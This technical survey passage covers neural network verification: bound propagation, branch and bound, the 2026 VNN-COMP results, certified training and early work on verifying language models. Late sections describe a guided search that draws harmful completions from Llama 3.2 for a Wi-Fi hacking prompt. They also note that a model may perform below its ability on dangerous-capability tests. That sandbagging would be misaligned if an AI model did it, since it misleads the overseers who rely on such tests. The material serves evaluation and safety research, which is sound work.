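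Restricting the architecture does little to make verification easier. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. According to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), the features that make a network hard to verify "are easily met in practical applications". One can verify a network by listing the regions on which it is linear, but their number grows roughly as n^(hd) for h hidden layers of n units and d inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, this gives 50^30, or about 10^51. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), which examines networks with few inputs or few layers, proves that no method can do fundamentally better on every network, assuming that 3-SAT needs exponential time, as most experts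 believe. Calculating the maximum output to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard.

These theorems concern the hardest networks of each size, such as those that encode difficult logic puzzles. A network trained to steer aircraft may be far easier, and Reluplex proved properties of networks with 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations of cases by considering a tiny fraction of them. NP-hardness also allows fast verifiers that are sound but sometimes answer "unknown". With unlimited time, a verifier can always settle a linear specification for a ReLU network. But for networks whose activation functions contain exponentials, such as the sigmoid and tanh, Bollig explains that deciding every statement in his specification language is equivalent to a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can solve that problem. Without activation functions, a network is linear,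 and linear programming verifies it quickly.

### Bounding the output with intervals, zonotopes and lines

Bound propagation avoids the search through cases. The simplest version, interval propagation, keeps a lower and an upper bound on every quantity and updates them layer by layer. In the small network, x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, so x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 both lie between −1 and 1. Each ReLU output therefore lies between 0 and 1, and their sum f lies between 0 and 2. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Interval propagation cannot prove claim A, because its upper bound on f is 2, which is more than 1.5.

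The bound is too high because the intervals do not record how the two ReLUs are related. An output of 2 would require x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 to both equal 1, which is impossible.

Zonotopes preserve some of these relationships. A zonotope describes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, each of which lies between −1 and 1. The inputs become x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e2, so their difference is z = 0.5e1 − 0.5e2, with no loss of information. A ReLU bends this straight relationship. For z between −1 and 1, its output lies in a band between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + 1/2, and a new unknown records the position within the band:

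- first ReLU: z/2 + 0.25 + 0.25e3
- second ReLU: −z/2 + 0.25 + 0.25e4.

Adding the two cancels z and leaves 0.5 + 0.25e3 + 0.25e4, which lies between 0 and 1. This is the exact range of f, and it proves claim A. Zonotopes aren't always exact, though. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar network as an example, ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) on the same inputs. The network's true maximum is 2, but the same calculation gives an upper bound of 2.5.

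Linear relaxation drops the requirement that the two lines be parallel. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output satisfies

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, so for z between −1 and 1 it is y = (z + 1)/2. A mixed-integer solver gets the same line if it lets the variable a take any value between 0 and 1, because adding the conditions y ≤ a and y ≤ z + 1 − a gives 2y ≤ z + 1.

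CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight that follows, until only the inputs remain. For claim A this takes one step:

f ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, the bound is exactly 1, and the proof is complete. In a deeper network the program must first calculate l and u for every ReLU in the earlier layers, so a loose bound near the input makes all the later ones looser.

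The lower slope α can be chosen freely, and the choice can greatly affect how tight the bound is. For the small network, the lower bound is α1(x1 − x2) + α2(x2 − x1), where α1 and α2 are the slopes for the two ReLUs. Slopes of 1 and 0 give x1 − x2, which can be as low as −1. Equal slopes give 0, the true minimum. Every choice gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the best one without risking a false proof. Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, does this search with gradient ascent, an optimisation method also used in training.

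### Why a verifier answers "unknown"

The methods in the last few paragraphs all use a set that contains every output the network can produce and usually some that it cannot. If the whole set is acceptable, so is every real output, and the proof is sound. If part of the set is unacceptable, the verifier cannot determine whether the network ever reaches that part, so it returns "unknown". For claim B, the upper bound of 1 is above 0.9, but that alone does not refute the claim, even though f does reach 1. Refuting it requires an input that violates the claim, such as (1, 0), and many verifiers search for such inputs with a separate attack program.

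True claims can fail in the same way. For inputs between 0 and 1, Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. Its output never exceeds 1. The linear relaxation gives

(x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + x2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2,

which is 1.5 when both inputs are 1. At that point the ReLU receives 0 and returns 0, but the relaxation allows it to return anything up to 0.5. A verifier that relies on this bound would answer "unknown" to the true claim that the output is at most 1.2. Tuning slopes would not help, because the upper line is already as low as a line can be.

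This is an instance of a general limit. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) recounts a theorem that a relaxation that treats each ReLU separately cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) finds no fundamental restriction for functions of a single input. That fits the good result for claim A, where f depends only on the difference between x1 and x2.

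Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much the limit matters in practice. They showed that many published methods, including the zonotope and CROWN families, are special cases of one framework, and that none of them can give tighter bounds than the framework's tightest relaxation. They then computed that relaxation for image-recognition networks, using more than 22 years of processor time across 1,000 machines.

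They measured robust error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies either as given or after some permitted change to the pixels. The table gives results for networks that classify handwritten digits and have two hidden layers of 100 units. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The exact solver had up to an hour per problem and did not always finish, so it gives only a range for the robust error of two of the networks.

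| Training | Permitted change per pixel | Robust error from exact solver | Upper bound from tightest relaxation | Upper bound from a fast linear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To make linear bounds tight | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the network trained on attacked images, at least 27% of the test images were ones that the exact solver had proved safe but even the tightest relaxation left undecided. Better relaxations of the same kind therefore could not have closed the gap. The last row shows that the result depends heavily on training. This network has the same shape, but its developers trained it to have tight linear bounds, and both the exact solver and the fast method did well on it. Salman and colleagues note that the barrier may therefore matter less to someone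 who can choose how to train the network than to someone who has to verify an existing one.

Researchers have got past the barrier by relaxing larger parts of the network at once. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) treats a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, which gives significantly tighter bounds. Other methods treat several ReLUs jointly. Mao and colleagues prove that these remain incomplete even if they handle every unit in a layer perfectly. In their example, the first layer can produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point (1, 1) halfway between them. Because the relaxation uses convex sets, any set that contains the first two points must also contain (1, 1), where the rest of the network would return 0, although the true minimum is 1. Dividing the input region into suitable parts removes the problem, but relaxing any fixed number of layers together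 does not.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines cheap limits with a search through cases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Calculate a bound for the whole problem. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise choose a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, and split the problem into one part for each sign.
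3. Calculate a new bound for each part, using the extra condition, and split again any part that remains unproved.
4. Report a proof once every part is proved. If a part has no ReLUs left to split and still fails, the property is false.

Interval propagation failed on claim A, but it succeeds if the inputs are first split by the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 − x2 is positive or zero, the second ReLU returns 0 and the first returns at most 1, so f is at most 1. If x1 − x2 is negative, the first ReLU returns 0 and the second returns at most 1, so f is again at most 1. Both bounds are below 1.5 and the two parts cover every input, so claim A holds. The same split fixes the failure on the network for the larger of two numbers. That network returns x1 if x1 is at least x2 and returns x2 otherwise, so its output is at most 1 in both parts.

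A split makes the chosen ReLU linear, so it no longer contributes any error, and the extra condition can narrow the ranges of other units. Some verifiers split the input region instead. Halving the range of x1 makes the interval bound for f exactly 1.5 in each half, which is just enough to prove claim A. Splitting inputs works well when there are only a few, but an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels.

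The procedure is complete because, at worst, it fixes every ReLU and leaves a set of linear problems equivalent to the exact encoding. The number of parts then doubles with each ReLU. The method is practical only if the bounds succeed early, so most research goes into better bounds and better choices of which ReLU to split. α,β-CROWN includes the sign conditions directly in its linear bounds, adds further conditions that rule out impossible combinations, and runs thousands of these calculations in parallel on graphics processors. For smaller networks it also uses a mixed-integer solver.

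For five image-recognition networks, Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 parts. They noticed that bounds nearly always improve with each further split. In four of the five networks, every split improved the bound along more than 97% of the paths through the tree. Their verifier therefore makes several splits at once, and goes back if it has made more than necessary. On 500 problems, this cut the average time by 17% to 30% compared with two leading tools.

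### Local and global properties

A proof of local robustness applies only to inputs near the point tested. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test an ACAS Xu network. At one point, they proved that the network's advice stays the same if no input changes by more than 0.025, but found a counterexample for changes of up to 0.05. At another, the advice was stable for changes of up to 0.1. Local robustness also doesn't show that the advice is correct, since a network can give the same wrong answer for every input near a point.

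A global property covers every input the system accepts. Some global properties are the same kind of property as local ones. Claim A covers all the inputs of the small network, but each possible violation involves a single run, so a verifier needs only one copy of the network. Global robustness is harder because it compares two runs, requiring the answers to agree for any two inputs that are close together. Computer scientists call this a 2-safety property. Fairness is another in Bollig's formulation, under which two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender must receive the same decision.

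To check such a property, Katz and colleagues placed two copies of the network side by side and required their inputs to be close. This doubles the number of ReLUs and makes the region as large as possible. They succeeded only with small networks.

No useful classifier can satisfy strict global robustness, which requires any two nearly identical inputs to get the same label. If someone gradually blends a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, the label has to change at some point, and two almost identical pictures on either side of that point get different labels. Researchers avoid this problem by taking account of the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen label. An earlier definition requires that if the classifier is confident about an input, every nearby input gets the same label. Athavale and colleagues found that this can still fail for networks that seem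 secure, because an input confidently labelled "dog" may be close to one labelled "cat" with low confidence. Their weaker definition requires two nearby inputs to get the same label only if the classifier is confident about both. It suits a system that passes low-confidence cases to a person, but gives less protection if the system acts on those cases too.

Their tool, TwoSafe, uses one zonotope for each run and a third to track the difference between them. When two pairs of inputs to the small network differ by at most 0.01 in each coordinate, analyzing the runs separately shows only that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so they could differ by as much as 1. Tracking the difference gives a tighter bound. Between the runs, x1 − x2 changes by at most 0.02, and a ReLU never increases a difference, so each ReLU output also changes by at most 0.02. The output f therefore changes by at most 0.04,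 which is twice the true limit of 0.02.

According to Athavale and colleagues, earlier tools for confidence-based global robustness could handle about 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe verified networks with up to 500 ReLUs in one layer, or 50 in each of six layers. These networks include one that classifies particles at the CERN physics laboratory and a 561-input network that recognises human activities from wearable sensors. Like other zonotope methods, TwoSafe is incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a property that holds.

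## How large a network can be verified

The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs the leading verifiers on the same problems and is the best evidence of what they can do. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million, but parameter count poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify.

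### The 2026 competition

Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, each with networks, specifications and time limits. The competing teams then vote on which to use. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the teams choose it, and the extended track if fewer do. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks, and the extended track added 245 problems from six more benchmarks. The organisers ran every verifier on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams chose a machine with a single 24-gigabyte graphics processor.

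A whole benchmark normally gets at most six hours of computing time, so benchmarks with many problems allow only a minute or two for each. The limit for the ACAS Xu networks was 116 seconds per problem, although the original 2017 runs took from seconds to days. Ladner and colleagues scale the scores so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100, which stops a benchmark with 1,080 problems from outweighing one with 12. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400, so it was at or near the top on almost every benchmark. Vibecheck, a verifier written largely by an AI model, came second and settled 3,108 problems.

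Proofs were much harder to obtain than counterexamples. One of the organisers entered SuperSimple as a deliberately basic baseline. It runs a standard attack to look for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Much of the benefit of a sophisticated verifier therefore comes from proving true claims that the initial bounds are too loose to prove.

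### Why the parameter count misleads

The following benchmarks are all from the regular track.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Region in each specification | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to every pixel of a photograph | 18 |
| Image generators, each joined to a network that judges the image | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges for all five inputs | 21 |
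| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Both inputs between −2 and 2 | 32 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Large ranges of flight conditions | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | A box around paraphrases of one sentence | 1,080 |

The top three rows account for only 71 of the 3,373 problems, while the tiny sentence classifiers account for nearly a third. The 94% success rate therefore mostly reflects results on small networks.

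The difficulty of verifying a ReLU network depends largely on how many ReLUs can switch state within the region, because a verifier has to approximate or split each of these. That number depends partly on how many inputs can change and by how much. For example, suppose a unit has 3,072 inputs and weights that average 0.02 in size. If every input can change by 1/255, the weighted sum can change by up to 3,072 × 0.02 / 255, or about 0.24. If only five inputs can change, the sum can change by about 0.0004. A ReLU that receives 0.1 for the original image might switch off in the first case but cannot in the second.

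The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its parameter count. If a specification for VGG-16 lets only one pixel change, that pixel affects only a small patch of units in the early layers. The other units in those layers keep exactly the values they had for the original photograph, so their values don't need to be approximated. Verifying the same 138 million parameters is far harder when every pixel can change. The large lattice networks have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero. In a benchmark for indoor robots, with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

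Some networks can also be harder to verify than others that compute the same function. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLUs can switch state. The competition includes networks rewritten this way because many older benchmarks have become too easy.

The vision transformers are so small because some of their operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, divides its input into tokens or image patches and mixes information between them with an operation called attention. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then applies a softmax. For two scores a and b, the softmax gives the first a share of e^a / (e^a + e^b). If both scores lie between 0 and 1, this share lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Interval propagation bounds the numerator and denominator separately,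 so it gives a range of 0.18 to 1.36, even though a share can't exceed 1.

Splitting is also less effective for curved activation functions. A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, but a curve stays curved on even the smallest region. For example, the straight line joining the ends of y = x² between 0 and 1 is up to 0.25 too high. Halving the range reduces the largest error to 0.0625, and no finite number of splits reduces it to zero. Branch and bound can still succeed if the property holds with some margin, but the argument that it must finish on a ReLU network does not apply to these functions.

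The vision transformer benchmark has other simplifications. Its two networks have only two or three layers, with three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) in each. The developers replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a spread recalculated for each input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear scaling after training. The resulting networks correctly classify only about 60% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

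Benchmark designers also choose which problems to include. For the vision transformers, they removed every image for which an attack with 1,000 random restarts found a counterexample and every image that a simple bound-propagation method could easily verify. Another image benchmark leaves out the easy proofs but keeps some images with known counterexamples. These choices help the competition separate good verifiers from weak ones, but the percentage of problems solved is not an estimate of the percentage of ordinary images that a verifier could handle.

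### Changes since 2025

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's competition, which used the same scoring and offered the same machines. By the next competition, the number of ranked verifiers had risen from seven to 13 and the number of regular benchmarks from 16 to 24. VGG-16 moved from the extended track to the regular one, which means at least half the teams now want to be scored on it. A new version of the specification language can describe properties that involve several runs or several networks, such as the requirement that a larger input never gives a smaller output.

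The largest network in the competition is still VGG-16, added in 2022, and the vision transformers were added in 2023. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) reports that α,β-CROWN won every competition from 2021 to 2025. The problems differ from year to year, so the totals don't measure progress directly, and the organisers are considering a fixed set of benchmarks to measure it.

Most of the recent progress has been in solving problems with less computation. *Clip-and-Verify*, which became part of α,β-CROWN in 2025, removes parts of the region that the bounds have already proved safe. It can prove a claim that defeats linear relaxation alone, that Bollig's network ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 never exceeds 1.2 for inputs between 0 and 1. The relaxed upper bound, (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, is low enough wherever x1 + x2 is at most 1.4. In the rest of the square, both inputs are above 0.4, and clipping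 continues from there:

1. With both inputs between 0.4 and 1, x1 − x2 lies between −0.6 and 0.6, and the bound improves to (x1 + x2 + 0.6)/2. This proves the claim wherever x1 + x2 is at most 1.8.
2. The remaining points have both inputs above 0.8. The bound is now (x1 + x2 + 0.2)/2, which is at most 1.1, so the claim holds everywhere.

The proof needs no splits at all. On larger networks, Zhou and colleagues report up to 96% fewer subproblems in some cases.

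### Verifying a deep network in parts

In deep networks, errors in the bounds tend to grow from layer to layer. If each of 20 layers doubled the width of the intervals, the final intervals would be about a million times wider than the first. Verifiers also run out of memory on these networks. To bound each unit in a layer, linear methods store a coefficient for every unit in an earlier layer, so two layers of 10,000 units can require 100 million coefficients for the upper bounds alone. Standard software keeps all these coefficients on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* uses techniques from training large models to spread them over several processors.

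*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, NeuralSAT, on image classifiers built from blocks of three layers. Both verifiers ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte processor when a network had more than nine blocks. The paper's tool, CoVeNN, instead cuts a network into consecutive parts and verifies them one at a time. If every output of the first part lies in some region, and the second part behaves acceptably for all inputs in that region, then the whole network behaves acceptably.

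Finding a suitable region is the difficult step. The region has to contain every output of the first part, but if it is too large, the proof for the second part fails. CoVeNN starts with a box that is certain to be large enough. In one small example, this box lets two intermediate values range from −5 to 5 and from −10 to 10, and the proof for the second part fails. Sampling produces values only from −2 to 2 and from −4 to 4, but a sample may miss the extremes. CoVeNN therefore picks a box between the two, with ranges from −3 to 3 and from −5 to 5, and tries to prove it with an ordinary verifier. That proof fails, but the bounds the verifier calculates do prove ranges from −4 to 4 and from −7 to 7. With this box, the proof for the second part succeeds, which completes the overall proof.

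Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN, which splits a network into parts and verifies each part separately, on 140 robustness properties of seven networks. CoVeNN proved 95 of them when it used NeuralSAT for the individual parts, while NeuralSAT on its own proved 14 and α,β-CROWN proved 11. The deepest network had 110 convolutional layers, compared with 21 for the deepest in the competition at the time, but only about 706,000 parameters. CoVeNN split it into three parts and proved 13 of its 20 properties. The method can fail on true properties because the boxes it uses to bound the values passed between parts discard all relationships between those values. It also never produces a counterexample. Every verifier in the study left the same 42 of the 140 properties unsettled.

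### Certified training and its cost

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error between the network's output for an image and the correct label. Certified training calculates bounds on the output for every image within a chosen distance of the original, then adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error those bounds allow. This favours weights that keep the bounds tight, for instance because fewer ReLUs can switch between active and inactive.

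Interval bounds are usually too pessimistic, however, so this penalty also discourages weights that would in fact be accurate and robust. A method called MTL-IBP therefore combines two errors:

loss = (1 − w) × (error on an attacked image) + w × (worst error allowed by interval propagation).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. A larger value makes the network easier to verify but generally reduces its accuracy.

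The 2026 competition includes six image classifiers trained in this way. Before selecting problems from them, the benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of images classified correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved local robustness. TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 categories.

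| Images and permitted change per pixel value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
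| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary training usually gives more than 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so even at the smaller radius, accuracy is more than nine percentage points lower. At 8/255, a change people can barely see, the network misclassifies more than two in five images even without an attack, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only about a third of the images. Few developers would accept that loss of accuracy for a guarantee against such small changes, unless mistakes caused by an attacker were especially harmful.

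Certified accuracy depends on both how robust the network is and how many images the verifier can settle. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one but may be more robust, because if every unsettled image were robust, its figure would rise to 74.6% and the normal network's to 72.6%. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 images unsettled. At 1,000 seconds each, these images alone took almost 35 days of computing time.

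### Language models

The smallest networks in the table of benchmarks, the sentence classifiers, are also the competition's main test on language. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, first converts a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. A classifier with 128 ReLUs then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. For each such question, the benchmark's designers generated paraphrases and found the smallest box containing their embeddings. The specification requires the classifier to give the right answer at every point in the box. A proof covers the classifier but not Sentence-BERT, and the embedding of a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

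Verifying a language model itself also requires a region of embeddings, because words, unlike pixel values, cannot change gradually. The simplest region contains every point within a small distance of a prompt's embeddings. It usually includes no other prompt, so a proof covers slight numerical disturbances but no rewording. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use synonyms to define a more meaningful region. For each token, they take the smallest convex set that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms, then combine these sets for the whole sentence. If each of ten words has five possible forms, one region covers about 9.8 million sentences. The region also contains points between the words that match no text, and bad behaviour at any of these points would prevent a proof even if the model behaved well on every real sentence.

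The largest complete language model in this work is the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters and 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward network, and it chooses among 50,257 tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the model's most likely next token stays the same for all embeddings within a given radius. Bounding every token's score together would take too much computation, so the method uses a zonotope to bound the few highest scores and a cruder limit on how fast the others can rise. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples. The researchers estimated the cruder limit from experiments and added a safety factor, so these results are not strict proofs.

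Ladner and Althoff obtained sound bounds for GPT-2, but only for one block at a time, noting that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They bounded how closely a simpler network, used to interpret the block, matches the original. They built the sets they verified around values observed when sampled inputs pass through the model, so the sets may not contain every value that the earlier blocks can produce.

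| Model | Parameters | Part covered | Region | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition's sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Classifier only | Box around embeddings of paraphrases | Class stays correct | Exact proofs or counterexamples possible |
| BERT-tiny, in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | 4.4 million | Whole model | Small radius around eight tokens | Judgement of a film review as positive or negative stays the same | Tested on 100 samples |
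| GPT-2, in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | 124 million | All 12 blocks | Fixed radius around the embeddings | Most likely next token stays the same | Tested on 50 samples per radius |
| GPT-2, in Ladner and Althoff | 124 million | One block at a time | Set built from sampled variants of a sentence | A simpler network stays close to the original | Sound bounds for each block |

Ladner and Althoff propose extending such proofs to the whole model with a chain like CoVeNN's, in which each block's possible outputs must fit inside the set verified for the next block. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the verified set is still about five times too small. Enlarging it would loosen the bounds there and in later blocks. Carrying a single region through all the blocks also usually makes the bounds too loose to be useful.

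Other researchers are working on parts of the same problem. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check claims about small circuits extracted from a model. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT, a method of representing regions for large GPT models. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), Liu, Zhang and Zhao aim for more precise proofs by starting with a rough approximation and tightening it where a proof fails. BEAVER handled a model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times the size of this GPT-2, but only for one exact prompt at a time.

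Many of the properties people would like to prove are false, so better verifiers would not be enough. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's most likely next token changed in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be reasonable, in which case the specification is too strict. In other cases the model is fragile, and its developer would have to retrain it before the property could be proved.

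## Evidence that exhibits an object: counterexamples and certificate functions

A single object can settle some claims about a network. The input (1, 0), where f = 1, disproves claim B, that the small network's output is at most 0.9. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input, regardless of whether the input came from a careful verifier, a lucky guess or a buggy program. Universal claims rarely have such short proofs. But for a system that acts repeatedly, a suitable function can prove that the system stays safe forever, and this function can also come from an untrusted source, provided that somebody checks it.

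### Validating a counterexample

The 2026 verification competition included a verifier with this kind of bug. Agate, an early prototype, corrupted its counterexamples in the last step before submitting them. The organisers ran the networks on the submitted inputs and rejected the counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues count 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate, which finished last with no points. The bug harmed only Agate's score because the organisers could check the counterexamples themselves.

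Rounding can undermine even this check. Earlier competitions allowed for it by accepting counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance. As a result, a counterexample to a true claim can be accepted. For example, the small network's output never exceeds 1.00005 for inputs between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, (1.0001, 0) would be allowed, and its output of 1.0001 exceeds 1.00005. One verifier could then prove the claim while another refuted it, and the organisers might have to accept both answers.

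Under the 2026 rule, the input must meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and compare the output with the specification. If the output clearly violates the specification, the counterexample is accepted, and any verifier that reported a proof loses points. If the output misses being a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but verifiers that reported a proof lose none. This applies to the input (1, 0) for the claim about 1.00005, because its output is 0.00005 too low. Two verifiers could therefore still earn full points for opposite verdicts.

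Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because a counterexample very close to the limit may still be valid with one version of the software and invalid with another. A counterexample that breaks the limit by a wide margin, such as (1, 0) for claim B, avoids this problem.

### Adding up harmful responses

Witnesses can also prove a lower bound on a probability. In the earlier example of the stored password, a single rejected response proved that the model gives an unacceptable response at least 24% of the time. Each other unacceptable response found adds its own probability to this minimum, and any that the search misses could only make the true probability higher.

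Nazeri and colleagues use this principle to calculate lower bounds on harm. To guide the search, they collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. They record the internal values that each answer produces in the model under test, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one to get a direction in the model's internal space that tends to be associated with harmful text. The search then extends the partial responses that are fairly probable and close to this direction. If the direction fails to capture harmfulness, which is possible, the search finds fewer harmful responses and the bound is lower but still correct.

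In one experiment, the prompt asked the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 for software to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi. The oracle rejected any response that named one of three tools. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful response, which gave the probability of one an upper limit of 9.2% with 95% confidence and a lower limit of zero. With the same budget, the guided search proved that this probability was at least 4.3 × 10^−8, or about one response in 23 million.

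Nazeri and colleagues compare ordinary sampling with a guided search in 40 cases, covering four prompts, two models and various sampling settings. Ordinary sampling never found a harmful response, while the guided search gave a proven bound above zero in 38 cases. Some of these bounds are too small to matter in practice, and the lowest is about 10^−34. The harmful responses that the search found may be more useful than the bounds, since a developer can use them to retrain the model.

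The witnesses are only as meaningful as the oracle. In one of the Wi-Fi responses, the model warns that hacking is illegal and then mentions Scapy, a widely used package for analysing network traffic. The response counts as harmful because Scapy is on the oracle's list of forbidden words. This proves that the model can write a forbidden word, but many people would not consider the response dangerous.

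In the two cases without a positive bound, the search found nothing and returned a lower bound of 0. That bound holds for every model, including one that always gives harmful answers, so the method can never prove a model safe.

### Why a failed search proves nothing universal

A search that finds no counterexample can prove that none exists only if it covers every case. Otherwise, it shows only that this method, with the computation allowed, did not find one. SoundnessBench, one of the competition's benchmarks, tests how much this matters by using networks trained to have counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. On its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and a verifier called PyRAT found seven. SuperSimple, the basic verifier that relies on a standard attack, found none. It proved 11 of the claims and left 49 undecided, of which at least 45 were false.

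SobolBox, another competitor, reports a claim as proved when its search finds no counterexample. It searches for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling and optimisation, then checks whether they are acceptable. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", since the true extremes may lie beyond the ones it finds. The organisers accepted 204 of these verdicts because they count a verdict as correct unless it is refuted. On the image generators, they marked two of SobolBox's verdicts as wrong, and the 300-point penalty cancelled all the points it had earned on that benchmark.

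Tests of a model's abilities have the same asymmetry. One success shows that a model can solve a problem, however many attempts failed before it. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have written a poor prompt or allowed too little time. The model may even have performed below its ability. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore much weaker evidence that the model lacks them than a high score is that it has them.

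### Functions that prove safety over time

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads a system's state and chooses an action, which changes the state. A proof that the system stays safe must cover every state it might reach, and the system may run with no time limit.

Suppose a robot walks along a ridge, and x is its position in metres to the right of the centre line. The edges are at −2 and 2. Each second the slope doubles x, and a controller then moves the robot back by up to 1 metre. The controller is a network with two ReLUs:

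u(x) = ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1.

This equals 2x when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it is −1 or 1 outside that range. The next position is 2x − u(x).

If the robot starts at 0.9, it moves to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0, where it stays. If it starts at 1.1, it moves to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and then 2.6, which is over the edge. If it starts at 1.0001, it stays on the ridge for 13 seconds and falls during the 14th, so a ten-second simulation would miss the fall.

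A proof for all time needs a set of states that the robot can never leave. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, define such a set as the states where some function V is zero or negative. Two conditions must hold:

- **Constraint satisfaction:** if V(x) ≤ 0, then the state x is itself acceptable.
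- **Forward invariance:** if V(x) ≤ 0, then V is also zero or negative at the next state.

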